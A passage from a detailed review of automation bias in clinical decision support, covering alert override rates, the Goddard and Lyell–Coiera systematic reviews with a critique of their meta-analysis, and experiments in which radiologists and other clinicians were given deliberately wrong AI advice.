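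A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on it. The most common reasons in the Saudi hospital were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and a promise to adjust the dose (27.1%), so in most overrides the doctor claimed to be acting on the alert. A reason chosen from a menu is weak evidence of what the doctor did next, though. Many overrides are also correct. The allergy alerts came from 9,111 patients, about 11 alerts each, and most concerned opioids. The most common recorded reactions were itching, rash and nausea, which often don't rule out using the drug again.

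Doctors who override nine alerts in ten cannot be withholding safe medicines at anything like the students' rate of 64%. Commission errors after false alerts are therefore probably much rarer on wards than in the simulation, at least for the common kinds of alert.

Doctors may accept alerts more often when they seldom see them and have reason to respect them. According to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors overrode only 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%) that a patient's genes affected how the body handles certain painkillers. The rate varied from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology, and was 60% where the patient had taken such a painkiller before. The students gave a similar reason for overriding some alerts, which was that the patient usually took the medicine.

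The override rates don't measure omission errors, because a doctor can override an alert only if one appears. It can even be sensible to ignore most of a program's alerts and still rely on the absence of an alert. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 orders are dangerous, and that the software gives an alert for nine of these and for 200 of the 990 safe orders. Of the 209 alerts, 200 (96%) are false alarms, so a doctor who overrides nearly all of them is nearly always right. Only one of the 791 orders without an alert is dangerous, so the absence of an alert cuts the risk from one in 100 to about one in 800. Mammogram readers faced much the same situation, since most healthy films had prompts and films without prompts carried a lower risk of cancer.

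A doctor who overrides most alerts but still relies on them to flag dangers can miss more than one working without the software. If a doctor working alone misses half of the dangerous orders, as the students did, five of ten reach the patient. Suppose that with the software the doctor stops looking for dangers, overrides 90% of alerts without reading them, and catches only 22% of the dangers that trigger no alert, as the students did. About nine of the ten dangerous orders then reach the patient. This is a deliberately bad case because it assumes that doctors override dangerous and trivial alerts alike, which careful doctors presumably don't. In the allergy data, though, clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others, a difference too small to protect many patients.

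Attitudes to alerts fit this account too. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* notes that professionals typically prefer alerts to tools in which they look interactions up, even though they override up to 90% of alerts. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked physicians and hospital pharmacists which of these alerts the hospital could switch off. They found that a hospital-wide switch-off would be problematic, partly because physicians differ in what they know about drugs. A surgeon may learn something from an alert that a cardiologist dismisses every day. These findings don't prove that anyone relies on the absence of alerts, since people may want alerts as a backstop and still do their own checking.

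Direct evidence of reliance in hospitals is mostly descriptive. In *Overdependence on Technology* (2007), Campbell, Sittig and colleagues treat reliance as an unintended consequence of computerised order entry, which doctors use to prescribe and order tests. Their evidence is qualitative. The wider project collected 380 examples of unintended consequences from fieldwork and a meeting of experts, and overdependence was one of nine kinds. A companion paper, *Some unintended consequences of clinical decision support systems* (2007), examined 47 examples involving these systems. One of its themes was that the software had shifted or eliminated tasks that people used to do. If one of those tasks was a second person's check of the order, there is one fewer chance to notice a missing alert.

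Such examples show that dependence occurs in working hospitals, but not how often it occurs or how many errors result. Dependence is also broader than automation bias. A ward that cannot prescribe when its computers go down depends on them heavily, even if its doctors check every order the rest of the time.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for hospital safety staff, cites Campbell's paper for the claim that people are less likely to question automation once they perceive it as reliable at least 70% of the time. Campbell's paper is qualitative and could hardly have established such a threshold. The number probably comes from laboratory work like the aviation studies from which Goddard took the same figure. The claim is about perceived rather than actual reliability. The students' software was right in only half of its scenarios, but they had heard that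 it was highly accurate, and a student who never opened the reference had no way to find out otherwise.

Prescribers on wards have some reason to doubt that an order is safe even when no alert appears. The American patient-safety agency AHRQ notes that, in usability tests, order-entry systems with clinical decision support still let clinicians enter unsafe orders.

### Students, and a danger on every list

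Using students gave the study participants with similar training, but it probably raised the error rates. Experienced prescribers know many of the dangerous combinations by heart, so a missing alert should matter less when they prescribe familiar drugs. Students had also not yet learned, from years of trivial alerts, to click past them. However, a doctor who has used the same system for years has had far more time to learn that an order without an alert is usually safe than a student has in a single session. The students also worked without time pressure or competing patients, so they had a better chance to check than most ward doctors do. Lyell and colleagues make no claim about how often the errors would occur in practice.

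Every list contained exactly one dangerous medicine, which could have biased the results in either direction. On a ward most lists contain no serious error, and a doctor who rarely finds one may search less than students who met one every few minutes. In that case, the experiment would understate how many dangers doctors miss. But students who worked out the pattern would have known to stop searching once they found one. In a scenario with incorrect CDS, the false alert seemed to identify the dangerous medicine, so a student who accepted it had no reason to look for another. Part of the 28.7-point rise in omission errors may therefore be due to the false alert rather than the missing one.

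The experiment can't separate the effects of missing and false alerts, because the two always occurred together. Lyell and colleagues acknowledged a related problem in 2019, saying they could not fully distinguish how checking affected each type of error. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, a laboratory study from outside medicine, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues treated wrong advice and missing advice as distinct failures, and examined each at the first failure after a run of correct performance. A prescribing experiment designed this way would include lists with a missing alert and no false one, which is what a doctor would usually see when the drug database has a gap.

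## What the systematic reviews counted and concluded

Two teams have tried to bring together studies like these, each of which tested one aid on one group of people. Goddard and colleagues did so before Goddard ran her own experiment with GPs. Lyell and Coiera published their review in March 2017, the same month as the prescribing experiment with students. The Goddard review is the source of two often-repeated figures, a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision after wrong advice and a 6% to 11% rate of switching from a right decision to a wrong one.

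### How Goddard and colleagues arrived at 74 studies

In her thesis, Goddard describes searching five databases of medicine, nursing, psychology, engineering and general science between September 2009 and January 2010. She looked for papers that combined words for automation or decision support with words for human behaviour and for errors, or with "automation bias" and its near-synonyms. The search returned 13,821 papers. Screening titles and abstracts left 467, a closer look left 119 and a full reading left 64. Nine more papers came from reference lists and one from personal correspondence.

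To qualify, a study had to observe people using an automated aid and report how well they used it, such as how often they followed wrong advice or how their accuracy changed when the aid failed. Goddard excluded papers that measured only the software's accuracy or only patients' outcomes, and studies of groups making decisions together. She accepted any field and any participants because she expected few clinical studies. About 30 of the 74 studies came from healthcare, and nearly half of those were on computer-aided detection. Another 26 came from aviation.

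A search like this can miss many relevant studies. Goddard notes that researchers often reported automation bias as a secondary finding, or not at all, and that averaged results can hide it, as they did in the British mammography trial. The 74 papers therefore probably over-represent studies in which someone had noticed the bias.

### Where the 26% comes from

Goddard chose the four clinical studies with the best quality scores and the most similar methods for a meta-analysis, which combines their results into one estimate. Three are the ECG experiments by Hillson, by Tsai, and by Southern and Arnsten. In the fourth, Sowan and colleagues (2006) asked nurses in a simulation to detect errors in giving continuous drug infusions to children, using either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

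| Study | Wrong with the computer's output | Wrong without it | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) | 43% |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) | 34% |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92–1.87) | 13% |
| Southern and Arnsten | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05–2.37) | 10% |
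| Pooled | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) | 100% |

The risk ratio is the share of wrong decisions with the computer's output divided by the share without it. The pooled ratio of 1.26 averages the four ratios, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

How many extra errors a 26% increase produces depends on how often people err unaided. If doctors working alone are wrong on 20% of a set of cases, a ratio of 1.26 puts them at about 25% when the computer is wrong (interval about 22% to 29%), or five more errors per 100 cases. If they are wrong on 5%, the same ratio adds just over one error per 100.

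The 26% figure also covers only the cases in which the computer is wrong, so it is not the extra risk of using decision support. A program that errs on one case in ten would add about half an error per 100 cases for the doctors who are wrong 20% of the time, before counting the errors it prevents on the other 90.

There is also little reason to expect the same ratio elsewhere. Hillson's doctors were wrong 70% of the time without the reports, so their ratio could not have exceeded 1.43 even if every doctor with a report had been wrong. The ratio can be much larger where people seldom make the mistake on their own. In the prescribing experiment, false alerts made the students nearly nine times as likely to withhold a safe medicine.

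### Choices inside the meta-analysis

Southern and Arnsten tested 105 residents, 56 of them with the false text, but the meta-analysis includes exactly twice as many decisions, 112 with the text and 98 without. The numbers fit if Goddard counted each resident once for reading the ECG and once for choosing a treatment. Seventeen residents with the false text recommended revascularisation, which leaves 28 misreadings among the 45 errors. Five residents without the text recommended it, which leaves 20 misreadings. The 48 misreadings match the number of residents who took the ECG for ischaemia or infarction. So the ratio of 1.57 combines a small difference in reading (50% against 41%) with a large one in treatment (30% against 10%).

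Goddard describes the pooled outcome as erroneous advice followed, but for Tsai's trial she used wrong readings. Residents in that trial agreed with the computer's wrong text nearly twice as often when they saw it, whereas the ratio for wrong readings was 1.19. Using agreement for that one trial would raise the pooled ratio to roughly 1.5.

Sowan's study doesn't fit easily with the others. According to Goddard's description, the computer produced the orders and the nurses had to catch mistakes in carrying them out, so it is unclear whether the computer gave anyone wrong advice. Leaving out that study and counting each of Southern's residents once, by their reading of the ECG, would give a pooled ratio of about 1.22.

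None of this removes the effect, but reasonable choices give estimates from about 1.2 to about 1.5, a wider range than the single figure of 26% suggests.

The interval was calculated as if every decision were independent, but Hillson's 120 decisions came from 40 doctors who made three each, so the interval for that study is probably too narrow. The calculation also ignores that Tsai's residents worked under both conditions, which may have made the interval too wide. Goddard found no statistical evidence that the four results differed, but four small studies were unlikely to reveal a difference. She also had too few studies to check whether journals had published mainly the positive results.

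All four also concern text that a clinician reads. The calculation excluded the mammography studies. In four of those, inaccurate software lowered both sensitivity and specificity. In four others, the software raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, and a few teams reported no automation bias. The 26% figure therefore does not apply to cancers that software leaves unmarked or to dangerous orders that trigger no alert.

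### Friedman's 6%, and the 12% beside it

Four other studies in the review asked clinicians for an answer before and after they used the computer. Goddard considers switches from a right answer to a wrong one the clearest measure of automation bias, and these occurred in 6% to 11% of cases across the four studies. The lowest figure comes from *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999).

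The study tested two programs for general diagnosis, ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference (QMR). A doctor typed in what was known about a patient and the program returned a ranked list of possible diseases. ILIAD covered 920 diseases and attached a probability to each suggestion, while QMR covered 623 and used five-point ratings of how findings and diseases are related. The participants were 72 faculty physicians, 72 senior residents and 72 final-year medical students at three American academic centres. Each worked through nine of 36 difficult cases based on real patients, listing possible diagnoses in order, first without a program and then with one of the two.

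One participant's data went missing, which left about 1,935 cases. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 764 of them (39.5%) before participants used the program and in 879 (45.4%) afterward. The correct diagnosis was added in 232 cases (12%) and dropped in 117 (6%), a net gain of 115.

The 6%, like the 5.2% for Goddard's GPs, is a share of all cases, not of initially correct answers. The table compares three of the before-and-after studies on the same basis. Westbrook and colleagues (2005) tested clinicians on questions before and after they used an online system, and the gain for that study is the difference between figures that Goddard gives.

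| | Friedman | Westbrook | Goddard's GPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 39.5% | 29% | 50.4% |
| Right after | 45.4% | 50% | 58.3% |
| Wrong to right, share of all cases | 12.0% | about 28% | 13.1% |
| Right to wrong, share of all cases | 6.0% | 7% | 5.2% |
| Right to wrong, share of right first answers | 15% | about 24% | 10% |

The rates are similar, at 5% to 7%, partly because the clinicians who started with the most right answers were the least likely to abandon them. Westbrook's clinicians abandoned about a quarter of their right answers and still gained by far the most.

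It is also unclear how many of Friedman's 117 cases were automation bias. Friedman and colleagues counted a case as right if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the participant's list, so a participant who shortened the list could lose the right answer without accepting a wrong one. The count did not depend on what the program had suggested, so it may include a few people who removed the correct diagnosis even though the program had listed it. The study had no control condition in which participants reconsidered a case without the program. And since users chose which findings to enter, some poor suggestions must have come from their own reading of the case.

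The highest figure, 11%, comes from McKibbon and Fridsma (2006), who let physicians choose their own electronic information resources to answer clinical questions. A physician can consult a sound reference and still reach the wrong answer, so calling that automation bias stretches the term. Of the four studies, Berner and colleagues (2003) is the closest to Friedman. It used a diagnostic program, and users switched to a wrong answer in 21 of 272 cases (8%).

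### What makes people rely too much, and what helps

Goddard and colleagues also collected the influences on automation bias that other researchers had proposed. They call influences that raise or lower the bias "mediators" and remedies "mitigators". The abstract of their review lists both without grading them, although the support for them varies a lot.

The factors supported by the most studies are trust in the aid and confidence in oneself. In three multitasking experiments, people who were more confident in their own decisions relied less on the machine. Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) found that less confident physicians were more likely to accept the computer's advice when judging skin lesions. But, like the results for Goddard's GPs, this is evidence about who takes advice in general, not about who gives up a right answer.

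Eight of the papers considered experience, and its effect depended on whether it was with the task or with the aid. People new to a task made more errors with an aid and also gained the most from it. In a study by Bailey and Scerbo, participants monitored an aid less well as they grew familiar with it.

In theory, people should rely more on whatever saves effort when they face heavy workloads, difficult tasks or time pressure, but the evidence is less clear. Several studies fit this prediction. However, in a study by Xu and colleagues (2007), harder trials improved performance, apparently because people inspected the raw information more closely.

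The remedies rest on less:

| Remedy | Results in the review | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fewer commission errors in one experiment, no effect in another. Training improved monitoring more consistently | Mixed for wrong advice, better for monitoring |
| Accountability | Two studies found fewer errors among people told that they would have to answer for their decisions. A third found no effect of telling them, but fewer errors among those who felt accountable anyway | Mixed |
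| Less prominent advice on the screen | Clinicians using a diagnostic program were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was prominent. Moving a monitoring task to the centre of the screen changed nothing | One clinical study |
| A confidence level with each piece of advice | People relied on the aid more appropriately than when they had one overall figure for its reliability | One study, not clinical |
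| Information instead of a recommendation | Wrong output did less damage when the display described the problem than when it told people what to do | One study, not clinical |

Accountability may be the hardest of these to carry over to a hospital. According to *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring with AI, the flight-simulator experiments reduced the bias by making people responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The students in a simulator have no such responsibility until an experimenter gives it to them, but doctors already sign every prescription and can be sued over it, so accountability may already have had most of its effect on them. The result about people who felt accountable could simply mean that careful people make fewer mistakes.

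The last three remedies are called mitigators, but they can also do harm, because they make good advice easier to overlook along with bad. Goddard's GPs rejected good advice about four times as often as they gave up a right answer, so a fainter display could well have done them harm. Attaching a confidence level to each suggestion is more promising in principle, because it could reduce the influence of bad advice without affecting good advice, but only if the program can estimate when it is likely to be wrong.

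### Checking that costs as much as doing the task

Lyell and Coiera started from a disagreement between human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, and clinical research. Human-factors researchers mostly held that automation bias arises only when people are doing several tasks at once. The studies behind that view used cockpits and control rooms, whereas a resident reading an ECG in Tsai's trial had no other task.

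To compare the two literatures, Lyell and Coiera searched nine databases for studies published from 1983 to 2015. They included only studies in which an automated aid led to errors and participants could have checked the aid and done the task by hand. This excluded people who had no choice but to rely on the aid. Of 890 papers, 40 qualified, and only six of those came from healthcare, compared with about 30 that Goddard had accepted under looser rules.

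The reviewers grouped the studies by task, noted the type of automation and whether participants had other work to do, and rated each task for verification complexity, meaning how hard it is to check the automation's output. At one extreme, if an ECG machine prints a heart rate of 35, a doctor can check it in seconds by measuring the gap between two beats on the squared paper. At the other, if mammography software leaves a film unmarked, a reader can confirm that there is no cancer only by searching the whole film and judging every doubtful shadow. This repeats the original task, so the software saves no work for a reader who checks properly.

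Automation bias did occur in single tasks, which typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and were hard to verify. This is strong evidence against the claim that the bias requires multitasking, because one sound counterexample is enough to refute it, and Tsai's trial, which had a control condition, is one. Goddard had reached the same conclusion in her own review.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that difficulty in checking causes the bias. Diagnosis and monitoring also differ in other ways, including who the participants are and how often the aid fails. Rating a task's complexity also takes judgement. And because Lyell and Coiera included only studies in which errors occurred, their review can't show how often people perform difficult single tasks with an aid and make no errors.

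Lyell and colleagues found no effect of complexity in the prescribing experiment, but they did not directly test the complexity of verification. The complex scenarios had longer lists of medicines, which made the whole task bigger without making any single check harder. To confirm that a medicine suited the patient, students still had to open one page of the drug reference, with somewhat more facts about the patient to keep in mind. An experiment on verification complexity would have kept the list the same and varied the page, so that some students found the contradiction in the first line and others had to combine a kidney test with a dose limit further down.

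Another comparison within the same experiment fits the theory better. Students were about three times as likely to open the relevant page after a false alert, when checking meant opening one page, as when there was no alert and finding a danger meant checking every order. But a false alert also draws attention to a particular drug, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody was weighing up the effort.

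Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias is associated with the mental effort a decision task takes, and suggested reducing that effort as a remedy. But in their later results with the students, those who missed dangerous medicines had experienced less mental load than those who caught them. Both findings could hold if the effort of checking is what matters and people avoid it by not checking. In that case, giving doctors less to do would help little, whereas showing the patient's allergies and kidney function beside the order might help a good deal, because doctors could check them at a glance. Lyell's team noted, however, that attempts to get people to verify had so far had limited success.

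### Weak points common to both reviews

Few of the studies in either review were adequate for measuring automation bias. Lyell and Coiera found that few had reported whether errors exceeded those in a control condition by more than chance would explain, and Goddard could pool only four studies. The reviews also do not independently confirm each other, because both drew on the same human-factors experiments and overlapping databases.

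Researchers also used measures that can't be converted into one another. Some counted how often users changed a correct answer to a wrong one, some measured the share of wrong advice that users followed, and others tested whether users' accuracy fell when the aid's did. Results differed on whether omission or commission errors were more common. Skitka found more commission errors in two studies, while Mosier and colleagues (1997) recorded omission errors on 55% of opportunities and no commission errors.

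The largest gap is that researchers made wrong advice common to have enough of it to study, as they did with the Brno fellows, the GPs and the students. Goddard's review contains evidence, mostly from aviation, that this matters. People watched an unreliable aid more closely and grew complacent with one that was highly but not perfectly reliable. In practice, clinicians may therefore accept a rare error more readily than the experiments suggest, but they also meet far fewer errors. Neither review had the data to show which difference matters more.

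### Set against the benefits

The trials of decision support in ordinary care are much larger. Kwan, Lo and colleagues pooled 122 controlled trials, with about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians, in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (2020). Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 7.6). The gain for prescribing alone was 4.4 points. Results varied between trials far more than chance would produce, and a quarter of the trials reported gains of between 10 and 62 points.

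This is good evidence that decision support changes what doctors do as its designers intended, but we can learn almost nothing from it about automation bias. Kwan and colleagues excluded specialised diagnostic systems, such as those for medical images, and all simulated patients, so none of the experiments on wrong advice could have qualified.

The trials' definition of success also hides errors from automation bias, because patients count as successes if they receive the care the system recommends. Suppose a system prompts doctors to prescribe a drug to a group of patients, including the one in 100 whose kidneys can't tolerate it. A doctor who follows the prompt for that patient makes a commission error, but the trial records an improvement unless the researchers had already excluded such patients from the target group. The trials also miss omission errors, because nobody counts the problems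 that the system wasn't built to flag.

Both kinds of error would eventually affect patients' health, where the gains were tiny. In the 30 trials that reported clinical endpoints, such as reaching a target blood pressure, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. As Kwan and colleagues point out, much recommended care is only loosely connected with the outcome measured. That alone could explain why the gain was smaller than the 5.8-point improvement in recommended care, so the difference should not be attributed to automation bias. But such a small gain does leave little health benefit to offset errors that the systems cause.

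Kwan and colleagues also looked for features associated with larger gains. Systems that required doctors to give a reason for declining the advice did 4.8 points better than the rest (0.1 to 9.6), and systems that let doctors carry out the advice directly from the alert did 4.4 points better (0.9 to 7.9). These are comparisons between trials, so something else about those systems could be responsible. Both features make it easier to agree with the computer than to disagree, the opposite of what Goddard's list of remedies recommends, and this evidence suggests that helping doctors follow good advice requires a different screen design from helping them resist bad advice.

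## Machine-learning aids tested with wrong advice

The two reviews of automation bias covered no studies after 2015, so they provide little evidence about aids built on deep learning. Such software learns to recognise disease from large numbers of labelled examples instead of applying criteria written by a designer. It is often more accurate than the older programs, which gives clinicians a better reason to rely on it. Researchers have since repeated many of the older experiments with advice from such software, or with advice they only presented as coming from it.

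### Wrong advice against unaided accuracy

In the best-known of these experiments, from Cologne, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The experiment can't show whether wrong advice made anyone do worse than they would have done alone.

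Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with reading without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. As in the Brno ECG experiment, each drop therefore combines the gain from right advice with the loss from wrong advice. Wrong suggestions lowered the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by about 30 points if they would have rated half the mammograms correctly on their own, but by only about 5 points if they would have rated 25% correctly.

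Three other studies do have an unaided baseline. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists in Rhode Island read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, each X-ray was labeled "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly by a new program in each session, and the experimenter read the label aloud. The researchers had written the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong. They dropped one radiologist who suspected the real purpose, leaving five.

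Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a commercial product instead of invented advice. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with the software. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked.

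The largest of the three is a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In it, 457 hospital clinicians reviewed short cases of acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease were. After two cases without AI, clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary model in some cases and from a deliberately biased one in others. One biased model predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

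| Study | Wrong output | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | Cancer labelled "Normal" | 97% | 67% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Healthy film labelled "Abnormal" | 49% | 14% |
| Taib and colleagues | Cancer left unmarked | 71% | 39% |
| Taib and colleagues | Healthy mammogram marked | 21% | 39% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Biased prediction, no explanation | 73% | 62% |

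(The figures for Bernstein's study are from the session in which radiologists were told that the AI's results would stay on file and saw no outline around the suspicious area.)

Wrong output lowered accuracy below the unaided level in four of the five rows, so the older finding also holds for machine-learning aids. The size of the loss is harder to establish. The radiologists almost never missed the four cancers mislabelled in Bernstein's study when reading on their own. Real software would seldom miss cancers that obvious, so the 30-point fall is probably larger than a hospital would see. It also rests on only 20 readings, of which about six or seven were misses. Because the session without AI always came first, any change in the radiologists' habits over the following months would look like an effect of the labels.

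The same problem affects the British study, and its extent can be roughly estimated from the fourth row of the table. When the software wrongly marked a healthy mammogram, readers were less likely to recall the woman than when they read without it, perhaps because they were more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session. The odds of recall fell by a factor of about 2.4. If the same factor applied to the cancers that the software missed, sensitivity would have fallen from 71% to about 50% even without any effect of missing prompts, leaving about 11 of the 32 points attributable to the software. This is a rough calculation from median values, but the raw 32 points may well overstate the omission effect.

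Another explanation is that the marks reassured readers. The software gave each mark a suspicion score and displayed every area that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram with marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the software. A reader could reasonably take a score of 10 to mean "probably nothing". Bernstein's films carried only the label "Abnormal", with no score, and the false alarms did mislead radiologists. In the older British trial, false prompts without scores also made readers more likely to mark a healthy spot.

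The eye-tracking results suggest that readers searched slightly less with the software, but the differences were tiny. Readers made 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancers with the software and 0.47 without it. Fixations also shortened, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The conference abstract by Taib's group gives this second result for healthy cases that the software had marked, whereas AuntMinnie, reporting on the later journal paper, gives it for the missed cancers. Either way, a difference of 0.02 seconds can hardly explain a large fall in sensitivity. The sociologists saw readers in the older trial take reassurance from the absence of a mark, which could explain more of it.

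### How far experience protects

In Cologne, even the radiologists with an average of nearly 11 years' experience were much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong, though they were swayed less than the others. When the suggested category was too high, the researchers' measure of bias averaged 1.2 for the very experienced, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 4.0 for the inexperienced.

Only five of the radiologists were very experienced, and deferring to the system may have been sensible for some of the others. The inexperienced group had read mammograms for an average of five months. They rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at a median of two. Someone with those beliefs should usually follow the system, but the beliefs were mistaken. The ten correct practice suggestions had encouraged those beliefs, and the system was then wrong on 12 of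 the next 40.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers with and without AI marks, a comparison the Cologne study lacked. They looked at brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. Some marks were false alarms on harmless variants, such as a slight widening where a small artery branches off. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only seven with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

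That is the clearest evidence that expertise protects readers, though each group probably had three readers, and the experts' average could hide changes in both directions. A simulation in Milan found a smaller difference. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, when radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, the least experienced pair followed it 41.7% of the time and the most experienced pair 30.0%. With about 60 such readings per pair, the difference is seven readings. Radiologists often disagree by one category anyway, so some of this agreement would have occurred without any advice.

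The largest study of specialists found much less reliance on AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions with AI support. According to a summary in an online catalogue of research on human–AI interaction, the dermatologists corrected an average of 10% of their initially wrong answers after right advice (relative AI reliance) and kept 86% of their initially right answers despite wrong advice (relative self-reliance). These measures work like the counts in Goddard's GP experiment. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, and those more inclined to trust technology relied on it more.

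When the advice was wrong, the dermatologists gave up about 14% of their right answers, compared with about a third for Goddard's GPs. But they also accepted only 10% of the software's corrections, while the GPs had accepted 38%. Specialists who behave like this gain very little from an aid. If they classified 70% of lesions correctly on their own, the software would have to be right about 77% of the time before it improved their accuracy on average. Experience here seems to make clinicians less likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong, as it did among the GPs.

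A later article, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), gives a very different account of a study with the same number of participants. It reports that among 223 healthcare professionals, correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as probable, while incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. The tenfold figure is presumably a ratio of odds, since the probability could not rise tenfold if the professionals were right more than one time in ten on their own. It is also hard to reconcile with dermatologists who corrected one error in ten. The two accounts probably describe different studies, so the dermatology experiment should not be cited for the tenfold effect.

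### Explanations, outlines and saved results

Many designers hope that AI will mislead fewer people if it shows what its output is based on. For images, this usually means a heatmap, which colours the areas that contributed most to the result. A radiologist who sees that the software relied on a rib or a patch of blur has a reason to ignore the result.

Jabbour's group tested this by randomising clinicians to see predictions with or without such explanations. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. That difference of about two points could easily be due to chance, even though the heatmaps highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. On these figures, using the model would lower overall accuracy if it was biased in more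 than about one case in five, or about one in three with explanations, if their small benefits are real.

The Milan study appears to contradict this. When radiologists saw heatmaps beside the recommendations, the share of altered recommendations they followed fell from 36.1% to 17.8%. Among the least experienced, it fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. Adjusting for other factors gave an odds ratio of 0.56, which implies a smaller overall fall, from 36.1% to about 24%.

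Two features of the design probably made the heatmaps look more useful than they would be in practice. The radiologists used the heatmaps in the last of the three conditions, after reading the same mammograms twice. More importantly, the researchers altered the recommendation after the AI had made it. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered model, they showed the basis for the original recommendation and would often have conflicted with the false one. When a program makes a mistake of its own, its heatmap fits the mistake, as it did with Jabbour's biased models. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the researchers see the study only as a demonstration that bias can be modified, because its 30% error rate was far above that of software in clinical use.

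Bernstein and colleagues tested two simpler choices. In one session, the AI drew a box around the suspicious area whenever it labelled a film "Abnormal". Radiologists in that session missed 20.7% of the cancers that the AI had labelled "Normal", against 33.0% without boxes (p = 0.04). The films showing those cancers had no box in either case. The researchers suggest that boxes on the other films saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for films without one. That may be right, but the session with boxes always came last, and the difference amounts to two or three readings out of 20.

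The other choice was whether to save the AI's result. Before one session the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's labels would stay in the patient's file, and before another that the labels would be deleted. Radiologists recommended a scan for 86.0% of the healthy films that the AI had mislabelled when the label was to be kept and 80.5% when it was to be deleted (p = 0.03). They missed 33.0% and 26.7% of the mislabelled cancers, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people are less willing to disagree with a computer when the disagreement is recorded. Nobody could be sued over decisions in the experiment, so the effect might be larger in clinical practice. But deleting the labels would make it impossible to work out later which mistakes had followed wrong advice, evidence that the American mammography registries also lacked.

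The six radiologists who took part are also among the paper's authors. This is less of a flaw than it sounds, because the researchers told them the study's purpose only after they had finished reading. The study does, however, describe only a few colleagues at one hospital.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025 in medicine and other fields, with 19,774 participants in total. They concluded that explanations make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Technical, demanding or even very simple explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among inexperienced people who know little about AI. They are more hopeful about designs that make users do some checking themselves.

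The review drew on a search for studies that mentioned overreliance and excluded those that dealt only with trust or acceptance, so it was less likely to include experiments in which people sensibly ignored bad advice. Its main conclusion nevertheless agrees with Jabbour's result. An explanation gives the clinician something else to check, and it reduces verification complexity only if judging the explanation is easier than judging the image.

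### Real software in screening and training

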